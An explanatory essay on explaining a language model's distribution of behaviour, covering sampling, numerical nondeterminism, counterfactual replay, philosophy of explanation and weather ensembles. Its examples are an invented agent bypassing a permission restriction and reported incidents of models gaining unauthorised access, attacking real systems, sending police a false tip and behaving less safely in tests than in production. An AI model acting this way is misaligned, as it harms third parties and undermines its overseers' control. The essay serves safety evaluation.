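# Explaining the distribution of a language model's behaviour rather than a single sampled answer

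## How a language model draws one answer from many

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on such models. The model builds an answer by picking one piece after another, usually with some randomness, so the same request can produce many different answers, some common and some very rare. Most explanations of a model's behaviour, and many safety tests, are based on a single answer. Whether one answer is enough depends partly on how the model produces its answers.

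### From tokens to completions

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 tokens. The text the model starts from is called the prompt. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The generated text, including any visible reasoning before the final answer, is called a completion.

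The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write this down for a prompt x and a completion y, in a form equivalent to:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A completion of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The output distribution consists of the probabilities of all the completions the model could give for a fixed prompt and settings. A sample is one completion drawn at random from this distribution.

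### An agent meets a permission error

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of its text runs as commands on a computer. Suppose an agent is copying some files, and one of its commands returns "permission denied". That message becomes part of the prompt, and the first token of the next completion determines what the agent does. The token "ask" has probability 0.90 and leads the agent to stop and ask the person in charge. The token "search" has probability 0.09 and leads it to look for a permitted route to the files. The token "override" has probability 0.01 and leads it to bypass the restriction. These numbers are invented, and one token seldom determines so much in real models, but the same arithmetic applies to more complicated cases.

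To draw an answer, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.90 gives "ask", one from 0.90 to 0.99 gives "search", and one above 0.99 gives "override". Each of these three courses is a branch. A completion that begins with "override" can continue in many ways, but the probabilities of those continuations, given that beginning, add up to 1, so the whole branch has probability 0.01.

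These probabilities describe text, so the 0.90 means that 90 completions in 100 would begin with "ask". It is not the model's estimate of how likely asking is to be the right thing to do. Wagner and Abend show that researchers often confuse such interpretations.

Several settings change the probabilities before the draw. One is temperature, the number by which the program divides every logit. Dividing by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001. Dividing these by their sum, 0.8182, lowers the probability of "override", and so of the bypass, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,200, although the model itself hasn't changed. A temperature of 2 takes square roots and raises the probability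 of the bypass to about 7 in 100.

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. At temperature zero, programs skip the draw and always take the top token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding gives "ask" every time, and it would still do so if the bypass had a probability of 0.3, as long as asking remained the most probable choice. A test that uses greedy decoding can therefore miss a behaviour that users would see often. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the most probable completion. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while another has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a completion with probability 0.06, although the second opening leads to one with probability 0.4.

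In top-p sampling, the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities together reach p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.95, the default in Google's *model parameters* documentation, "ask" and "search" together reach 0.99, so the program discards "override".

| Branch | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | Greedy |
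|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.703 | 0.909 | 1 |
| Looks for a permitted route | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.222 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Bypasses the restriction | 0.01 | 0.00012 | 0.074 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p applies its cut to one token at a time, so it is not a reliable safety filter. Suppose the agent reached the same bypass through two successive tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 against an alternative at 0.9. A cut at 0.95 would keep both tokens, and the bypass would keep its full probability of 1 in 100.

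Users of some leading models can no longer adjust these settings freely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, published in November 2026, requires developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests, and some values return an error. Google deprecated the same settings for its Gemini models in July 2026. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* had already advised keeping the temperature at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or worse performance on reasoning tasks. Outside testers of such models cannot count on being able to use greedy decoding, and instead receive a sample drawn at settings the company has chosen.

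### Why the same task can end differently

Answers vary with the wording of the prompt as well as with the random draw, because each wording has its own output distribution. If the instruction to the agent also mentions a deadline, the probability of a bypass might be 0.03 instead of 0.01. Drawing more samples from the original wording would not reveal this difference. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that models which look perfectly reliable on standard prompts fail with substantial probability once the prompts are paraphrased, reordered or made noisy.

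The remaining source of variation is numerical, and it can change the output even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs many additions for each token. A server also processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups the additions. A user's logits can therefore differ in their last digits depending on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied for the top place, it can swap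 them, and the text may differ from that token onward.

He requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He then replaced the chip's routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The replacements were slower, and in a separate timing test on a smaller model they increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42.

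Such differences can change test scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition disappeared. In one example, the most likely next word changed between runs, with "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

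Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to parallel threads on the chip, which may finish in a different order each time. According to He, however, the computations behind a model's output almost never depend on which thread finishes first, and repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result. Later measurements support He's account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same sequences twice, each on its own, and the top token didn't change in any valid run. It changed only when they put the sequences into a batch. The results of Yuan and colleagues are also consistent with He's account, since chip type, chip count and batch size can all alter the order of additions without any race between threads.

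Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured how often a swap happens. In a small model running in a 16-bit format, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were near-ties, with the two highest logits less than 0.05 apart. At that rate, if the steps were independent, a 300-token completion would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one swap. When a model generated whole solutions to school mathematics problems without the training remedy that the paper proposes, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

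Whether rounding could change the agent's choice depends on the size of the gap between logits. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09 correspond to logits 2.3 apart, and the gap between "ask" at 0.90 and "override" at 0.01 is 4.5. None of the 8,166 steps with a gap of 2 or more changed in that measurement, so rounding would be very unlikely to turn "ask" into "override" at temperature zero. In a longer run, it could still affect the decision indirectly by swapping two harmless words early on, which changes the text that the decision depends on. But repeating a request at temperature zero mostly shows what happens at near-ties, and studying a branch with a probability of 0.01 requires drawing samples.

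Numerical effects also disturb the draw. A random number generator starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed should give the same draws. Google, in its *Content generation parameters* documentation, promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response under a fixed seed. Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output the goal, because one canonical answer per prompt hides the rest of the distribution. Their objection seems right against relying on greedy decoding but much weaker against He's routines, because a server that uses them can still sample at temperature 1. A fixed seed then makes each sample repeatable, and changing the seed still produces the other branches.

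### Why the distribution has to be sampled

In the permission example, someone with access to the model's probabilities could read off the 0.01 directly. Doing this for all whole completions is infeasible because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 can produce up to 128,000 tokens in reply to one request. Nearly all of these texts have a negligible probability, but picking out in advance every one that matters would take a lot of computation.

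The probability of one exact text is not very informative. A completion of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁵, so even an ordinary long answer will almost certainly never appear again word for word. People want to know how probable a kind of answer is. To measure this, a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a completion shows the behaviour. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of P(y | x) over every completion y that the judge counts. Wagner and Abend give the same sum for events that a text can report in many ways, such as a coin landing on heads.

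The result depends on the judge as well as the model. If the agent finds an old copy of the locked files in a backup folder and uses it, one judge may count this as a permitted route and another as a bypass. The two judges' labels will then give different probabilities for the same model and prompt.

Nobody can compute the sum, so researchers estimate it by drawing many completions, applying the judge to each and counting the results. A thousand samples from the agent at temperature 1 would contain about 900 that stop and ask, 90 that look for a permitted route and 10 that bypass the restriction. The counts would differ somewhat from one set of samples to the next.

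Now suppose that, in real use, the agent samples the completion that begins with "override" and overwrites files it had no permission to touch. The log holds only that completion, but given the same prompt, the model would have stopped and asked nine times out of ten. What should an explanation describe when such a system does something that matters for safety?

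## Explaining one answer, a rate or a whole distribution

Someone who asks why the agent overwrote the files may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for the others.

### Four questions about one bypass

The narrowest question is why this particular completion occurred. The program picked "override" because the random number was above 0.99. A full answer also lists the prompt, the commands the agent ran and what each returned. The evidence is the log, plus the random number if the program saved it.

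A different question is why the bypass has a probability of 0.01 rather than, say, 0.0001. The program draws the random number after the model has computed the probabilities, so the number does not affect them. An answer has to describe how the model turns this prompt into a logit for "override" that is 4.5 below the logit for "ask", and what in its training led it to do so. The quantity to explain is the probability of the behaviour under this prompt, also called the elicitation probability or the rate.

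People also ask why the rate differs between two prompts or two models. In the example, mentioning a deadline raises the rate from 0.01 to 0.03. Explaining this difference can be much easier than explaining why the rate is 0.01 in the first place, because the explanation can ignore everything the two cases share. It may be enough to show that the prompts differ only in the deadline and that removing it brings the rate back down.

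Finally, someone may ask whether the behaviour can occur at all. One logged bypass shows that it can, for that prompt and those settings. Without such a log, the question is less useful, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never yields exactly zero. At temperature 1, almost any text is therefore possible in principle, including text so unlikely that nobody will ever see it. A top-p cut at 0.95 does reduce the probability of "override" to zero in the example. But a safety team usually wants to know whether the probability is high enough to matter across all the requests a system will handle.

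If an agent bypasses a restriction in 3 of 100 runs with a deadline and 1 of 100 runs without one, then "the agent bypassed the restriction because of the deadline" is a good explanation of the difference in rates. It is an incomplete explanation of any single bypass, because 97 of 100 runs with the same deadline end differently. It would be wrong to take the statement to mean that bypasses happen only under deadlines, since they also happen without one.

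### The argument for distributions

The argument for explaining distributions has three premises: safety decisions concern answers the model has yet to give, the output distribution governs those answers, and one sampled answer gives little information about that distribution. If all three are true, an explanation meant to support a safety decision should describe the distribution. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) defends a version of this view for reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. It argues that a single trace is inadequate for understanding what caused the answer.

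Decisions about releasing a model fit the first premise well because they concern conversations that haven't happened yet. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety tests as measurements of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The results help developers decide whether the model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should address.

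Investigating an incident, assigning liability and repairing the damage all depend on what happened in a particular run. If an agent overwrites someone's files, the owner needs to know which command ran, which files it changed and whether a backup exists. Knowing that 99 runs in 100 would have left the files alone doesn't help the owner recover them. A court deciding who pays will ask what this agent did, what its operator had told it to do and whether the harm would have occurred anyway.

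One incident can raise both kinds of question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a security exercise 43 times. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of the runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Someone affected by one of those runs needs an account of that run, while someone deciding whether to repeat the exercise with internet access needs the rate, 9 in 43, or about 21%.

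The second premise is true almost by definition for one fixed prompt and fixed settings. In use, however, a model receives many different prompts, and an agent's later prompts contain whatever its tools return. The rate over a whole deployment is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(bypass) = Σₓ P(x) × P(bypass | x)

If one copying task in ten mentions a deadline, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.012. If half the tasks do, the rate is 0.02, even though the model is the same.

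A distribution measured in a test may therefore differ from the distribution in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable production situations. All six behaved less safely in the tests, though other tests could make models look safer than they are in production. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

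The choice of prompts can make the same behaviour look extremely rare or very common. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents, comprising seven runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Yet in a simulated recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. These results are compatible because in most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to take such an action. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A description of a model's distribution of behaviour therefore has to specify the prompts, settings and tools it applies to.

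The third premise, that one answer gives little information, holds for some answers but not others. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the agent bypasses restrictions in 1% of runs or in 50%. A single run that ends in asking has a probability of 0.99 at the low rate and 0.50 at the high rate, so it moves the odds only to about 2 to 1 in favour of the low rate. A single run that ends in a bypass has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50, so it moves the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of the high rate. It also disproves the claim that the agent never bypasses a restriction, which no number of runs without a bypass could prove. One run still can't determine the rate, because a bypass in a single run is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate from 2.5% to 100%.

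The 50 to 1 ratio holds only if the tester drew the run at random. Investigators usually see a run because somebody noticed the harm or went looking for it. Someone who searches 1,000 runs will almost certainly find a bypass whether the rate is 1% or 50%, so reporting one hardly helps to tell the two rates apart.

A reassuring answer can mislead more than an alarming one. In one of the September cases, an internal research model was attacking a real system, realised that the system was real and stopped. Someone who read only the log might conclude that the model stops once it knows a system is real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points along the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the continuations, and the company concluded that the stop "may have been a lucky outcome". The continuations are therefore more useful than the log for deciding whether to use that model again.

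Another objection is that a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary each time it runs a forward pass to produce the next token. A researcher who explains why "override" received a logit 4.5 below "ask" has explained why "ask" is 90 times as probable, without drawing any samples. Studying a single prompt can therefore explain a distribution over next tokens, not just a single answer.

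The objection succeeds in the permission example, where the first token determines which branch the answer takes. It becomes weaker as a decision spreads over more tokens, because each forward pass gives a distribution over only the next token, given the earlier ones. An account of 1,000 passes along one completion leaves out all the texts that could have followed if a different early token had been sampled. Macar and colleagues contrast the deterministic forward pass of models that don't reason at length with the randomly sampled traces of models that do. That contrast seems too sharp, since a long answer without reasoning also consists of many sampled tokens, and what matters is how many of them the decision depends on.

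### Explaining an improbable event

An investigator who wants to explain the single bypass has to address its low probability. Philosophers of science argued for decades about whether anyone can explain a very unlikely event.

Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) treats an explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected. In one of Hempel's examples, a patient recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Most such patients recover, and this patient took penicillin, so recovery was very likely. An argument of this kind works only if the probability is close to 1. By this standard, asking, at 0.90, may just be explicable, while the bypass, at 0.01, has no explanation. Yet both outcomes come from the same distribution over three outcomes, and an investigator knows as much about one as about the other.

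Richard Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (1969). He argued that when a chance process produces an outcome, people understand the outcome by understanding the process and its probabilities. On his view, people understand an improbable outcome as well as a probable one, even though they had little reason to expect the improbable one. Hempel later gave up the requirement of high probability.

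Jeffrey's view supports the case for explaining distributions, because it implies that the same account explains both the bypass and the asking. But if one account covers every outcome, an investigator can't use it to explain why the agent bypassed the restriction *instead of* asking, which is often what people want to know after an accident. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that if the outcome was really a matter of chance, there is nothing more to find.

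Wesley Salmon asked which facts belong in such an account. A high probability isn't enough, as one of Salmon's examples shows. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't, so the vitamin explains nothing. In *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), a fact C is relevant to an outcome B within a class of cases A if it changes the probability:

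P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Salmon explains a case by dividing its class by every relevant fact until no further division changes the probabilities. He then gives the probability in each part and states which part the case belongs to. Suppose half of all copying tasks mention a deadline and the overall rate of bypasses is 0.02, but dividing the tasks by deadline gives rates of 0.03 and 0.01. The explanation of a given bypass then includes both rates and the fact that this task had a deadline. It omits the folder's name if the name makes no difference to the rate.

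Relevance in this sense is only a correlation, and two facts can be correlated because both depend on a third. Salmon later turned to causal processes for this reason. Language model researchers can often avoid the problem by editing the prompt themselves and keeping everything else the same.

Peter Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) deals with single chance events. His example is the decay of one uranium nucleus. Physicists first derive from quantum theory that any such nucleus has a certain small probability of decaying within a given time. They apply this law to the nucleus and deduce that it had that probability. Then they add, as a separate remark, that it did decay. The deduction establishes only the probability of the decay, not that it had to happen.

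For the agent, the corresponding explanation starts with the model's weights and the prompt, follows the forward pass to the probability of 0.01, and ends with the remark that the draw gave "override". Railton's standard is demanding because it requires the mechanism behind the probability. Counting 10 bypasses in 1,000 samples establishes the rate but doesn't explain it or any single bypass.

Railton also limited this kind of explanation to events that are truly undetermined. The agent's draw usually isn't, because the seed of the random number generator settles the number before the run begins. The same determinism affects Salmon's method, because dividing the runs by their random numbers turns every probability into 0 or 1. Strictly, then, the explanation should be that the agent bypassed the restriction because the generator produced 0.993. This is true and complete, but it gives no reason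 to change the prompt or the model. The number becomes useful when an investigator holds it fixed and changes something else.

### Replaying the same draw

Suppose the bypass in the log happened under the prompt with the deadline, where the probabilities are 0.88 for asking, 0.09 for looking for a permitted route and 0.03 for the bypass. The investigator wants to know what the agent would have done on that occasion without the deadline. New runs without the deadline end in a bypass 1 time in 100, but each uses new random numbers, so they show how the agent generally behaves under that prompt and not what it would have done on that occasion.

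Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, distinguish the two questions using terms from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention changes something and samples again, while a counterfactual changes something about a run that has already happened and keeps that run's chance events the same.

To keep them, the sampler has to separate the chance events from the model's own computation. The Gumbel-max construction does this. For each token t, the program draws a noise value U(t) from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). It adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

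chosen token = the t with the largest value of ln p(t) + U(t)

This rule selects each token t with probability p(t), so its output has the same distribution as ordinary sampling. But all the randomness is now in the noise values, so the prompt, the model and those values together determine the output.

Here is the replay for one invented set of noise values.

| Branch | Noise | ln p with deadline | Total with deadline | ln p without deadline | Total without deadline |
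|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Looks for a permitted route | 0.20 | −2.41 | −2.21 | −2.41 | −2.21 |
| Bypasses the restriction | 4.50 | −3.51 | 0.99 | −4.61 | −0.11 |

The deadline changed the outcome on this occasion, because with the same noise the bypass has the highest total when the deadline is in the prompt and asking does when it isn't. If the noise for "override" had been 5.50, the bypass would have had the highest total under both prompts (1.99 with the deadline and 0.89 without it), and the deadline would have made no difference.

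Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this replay into the samplers of two small open-weight models. They save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory, and regenerate the noise from it. Each later token uses its original noise with new probabilities computed from the edited text. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens.

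Their method has a property called counterfactual stability. If a change multiplies the chosen token's probability by at least as much as any other token's, the method chooses the same token again. For example, if the agent bypassed the restriction without a deadline, adding a deadline could not have made it ask instead. Chatzi and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail when the sampler also applies a cutoff such as top-p.

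Most logs don't record the random noise used in sampling. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it by drawing at random from the noise values that would have produced the observed text. They used this method to study edits to the model, with the prompt unchanged. Because the original text and its counterfactual share the same noise, differences between them come from the edit, not from chance. The comparison exposed side effects. Edits aimed at gender, for instance, also changed unrelated completions.

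For the bypass under the deadline, this inference gives probabilities instead of a single answer. Without the deadline, the agent would have asked with probability 0.61, looked for a permitted route with probability 0.06 and still bypassed the restriction with probability 0.33. These figures depend on the Gumbel-max construction. Other samplers produce the same output distribution for each prompt but give different counterfactual probabilities.

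| How the program turns randomness into a token | Would have asked | Would have looked for a permitted route | Would still have bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| One random number, tokens listed as ask, search, override | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One random number, tokens listed as search, ask, override | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Separate random numbers for each prompt | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

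For example, if one random number selects the action and "ask" is listed first, the bypass under the deadline means that the number was above 0.97. Without the deadline, a number from 0.97 to 0.99 gives "search" and a number above 0.99 gives "override", so the agent would not have asked in either case.

No amount of sampling can show which row is right, because all four samplers behave identically under each prompt. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both acknowledge this. Ravfogel et al. prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to the logits and takes the maximum, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution to reproduce the model's probabilities. But they assume that a model can be treated as such a sampler, and defend this assumption mainly by its long use in research on human choice.

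A particular server's code shows which sampler was running, but even then the answer may not explain much. When the sampler uses a single random number, listing the tokens in another order changes "would have looked for a permitted route" to "would have asked", and nobody would count that order among the reasons for the agent's behaviour. Gumbel-max avoids this particular problem because it treats all tokens alike.

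The two rates alone support one conclusion that holds for every possible sampler. With the deadline, 3 runs in 100 end in a bypass. Without it, 1 in 100 does, so at most one of those three bypasses would have happened anyway. The deadline therefore made the difference in at least two thirds of the bypasses that happened under it. Some American courts reason similarly about toxic substances, and accept that if an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, it more likely than not caused a given patient's illness. So measuring rates can help explain even a single event.

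### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. In one run it reached a page about a murder with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a perpetrator, and submitted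 the form with the name and contact fields empty.

Why this completion occurred is a question about the log. Anthropic's answer was that the model appeared to be producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic added, with good reason, that its view might change. In July it had attributed the earlier security incidents to the model's belief that its targets were simulated, because this belief appeared repeatedly in the model's reasoning. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements alone. By then it had rerun the model with altered evidence and examined the model's internal activity, and it concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation.

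The rate of such tips depends on two separate draws, one that selects the page and one that produces the completion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 page in 10,000 has a police form and the model submits a false tip on 1 such page in 5. Then 1 run in 50,000 ends in a false tip. That is very rare overall, but a team that reran the model on a page with a police form would find that it happens often there. A rule against submitting forms could lower the 1 in 5 rate, and a filter on web pages could lower the 1 in 10,000 rate. Anthropic could measure how much the gap in the instructions contributed by running the model on the same page with and without such a rule and comparing the rates.

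Whether the model can do this at all needed no further runs, since one tip proved it.

The police department's complaints were mostly about the event itself. Anthropic had discovered the tip only on September 28 and told the police in early October, a delay the department called unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached them. They could not have learned that from a figure for how often the model does such things. Anthropic's measures concerned future runs. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

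The company attributed most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This may well explain much of the overall rate, but it doesn't fit the false tip, because no restriction blocked submission of the form.

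## How weather forecasting moved from one forecast to many

Meteorologists also had to choose between describing one outcome and describing a distribution. Until the early 1990s, a weather centre ran a computer model once, from its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and issued the resulting forecast. The leading centres now run their models dozens of times for the same period, from slightly different starting states. Forecasters call the set of forecasts an ensemble and each forecast a member. Ensembles came into regular use for forecasts of up to ten days about forty years after the first doubts about single forecasts, and many forecasters opposed the change.

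### How small errors grow

Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, traces doubts about single forecasts to the early 1950s, when computer forecasting had its first successes. The meteorologist Eric Eady objected that nobody knew the atmosphere's starting state exactly, so a forecast should not treat that state as certain.

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once restarted a weather simulation by typing in numbers from a printout. According to the American Physical Society, the computer had stored the value .506127, but the printout showed only .506. Lorenz assumed the difference was too small to matter, yet the new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

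Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied the effect in three equations that describe a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength and direction of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. The equations have no random terms, so the same starting state always leads to the same future. Even so, the circulation reverses at irregular intervals, and two runs that start almost identically end up very different.

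Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost determines the height of the next. He simplified this relation to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number, and if the result is above 1, subtract it from 2. Under this rule, a small error doubles at every step. An error of one in a million grows to about 0.5, half the range, after 19 steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

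Lorenz concluded that, beyond some point in the future, nobody could predict the weather without knowing its present state exactly. He could not work out from his equations how far away that point was, and wrote that it might be "a few days or a few centuries". *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013) reports that Philip Thompson estimated the limit at about a week in 1957, and Lorenz at about two weeks in 1969.

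These figures are averages, and errors can grow much faster or slower on a given day. *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Palmer, 2018) explains why. If a quantity x changes at the rate F(x), a small error in x grows at a rate equal to the error times the slope of F. When F(x) = 2x, the slope is 2 everywhere. When F(x) = x², the slope is 2x, so the same error grows ten times as fast at x = 10 as at x = 1. The equations of the atmosphere contain similar products because the wind carries heat, moisture and its own momentum. Some forecasts therefore stay accurate for more than a week, and others fail within a day or two.

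### From one starting state to many

If the starting state is uncertain, a forecaster can try to predict probabilities directly. Edward Epstein's *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969) begins with a probability for every possible starting state and works out how the laws of motion carry those probabilities forward. The equation to solve is:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρF) = 0

Here ρ is the probability density of each state and F is the rate at which the laws of motion change that state. Under this equation, probability moves like a fluid that is neither created nor destroyed. Epstein assumed that the laws of motion are deterministic, so his probabilities express only uncertainty about the initial state. In a language model, by contrast, sampling adds randomness at every token.

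In a small test system, Epstein's method had a significantly lower mean squared error than a single forecast and also showed how uncertain the forecast was, but it needed far more computation. Buizza (2018), in *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*, puts the number of variables in operational weather models at between a million and ten billion. Even if each of a million variables could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of one million states to follow. Meteorologists therefore turned to sampling, as researchers do with language models, which have too many possible completions to sum over.

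In 1974 the American atmospheric scientist Cecil Leith examined a method he called Monte Carlo forecasting. A forecasting centre picks a few starting states compatible with the observations and runs its ordinary model from each. *An Ensemble Forecasting Primer* (Sivillo, Ahlquist and Toth, 1997) reports Leith's finding that roughly ten runs seemed enough to make real improvements in forecasts six to ten days ahead.

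A short calculation shows why so few can be enough. Suppose the real weather and the members are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². The expected squared errors are then:

one member: 2σ²
average of m members: (1 + 1/m)σ²

With ten members the error is 1.1σ², and no number of members can bring it below σ², so ten members achieve 90% of the possible improvement. Ten members are much less useful for finding rare events. A storm with a 2% probability would be missing from all ten members 82% of the time, and from all members of a 50-member ensemble 36% of the time.

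The first ensemble in regular use produced monthly forecasts. In the 1980s the UK Met Office sold 30-day forecasts for ten British districts to customers such as utility companies, based on statistical relations with factors such as sea surface temperatures. In November 1985 Tim Palmer, James Murphy and their colleagues added an ensemble of seven model runs. The runs started from estimates of the state of the atmosphere at successive times, 12 hours apart. The team sorted the seven predicted circulation patterns into groups and derived rough probabilities from them. The ensemble fitted easily into the service because the existing forecasts were already expressed as probabilities. Palmer believes this was the world's first real-time probabilistic ensemble forecast made with numerical models. Its results were not very reliable, partly because the model's winds had severe errors.

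### The dispute over computing time

In 1986, Palmer moved to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which specialises in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. He wanted the same kind of ensemble there, but many colleagues disagreed. Experiments with global models in the 1960s had suggested that single forecasts could be useful at least ten days ahead, and ECMWF had been founded because of that result.

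The following account of the dispute comes mostly from Palmer, who led the winning side. His opponents accepted that chaos eventually ruins forecasts, but argued that medium-range forecasts lie within the two-week limit. They therefore thought a centre should spend most of its money and computing time on making its single forecast as accurate as possible. They expected the occasional complete failures to disappear as models and observations improved. They also objected that an ensemble would take staff and computers away from the best single forecast in the world, and some doubted that anyone could use the probabilities it produced.

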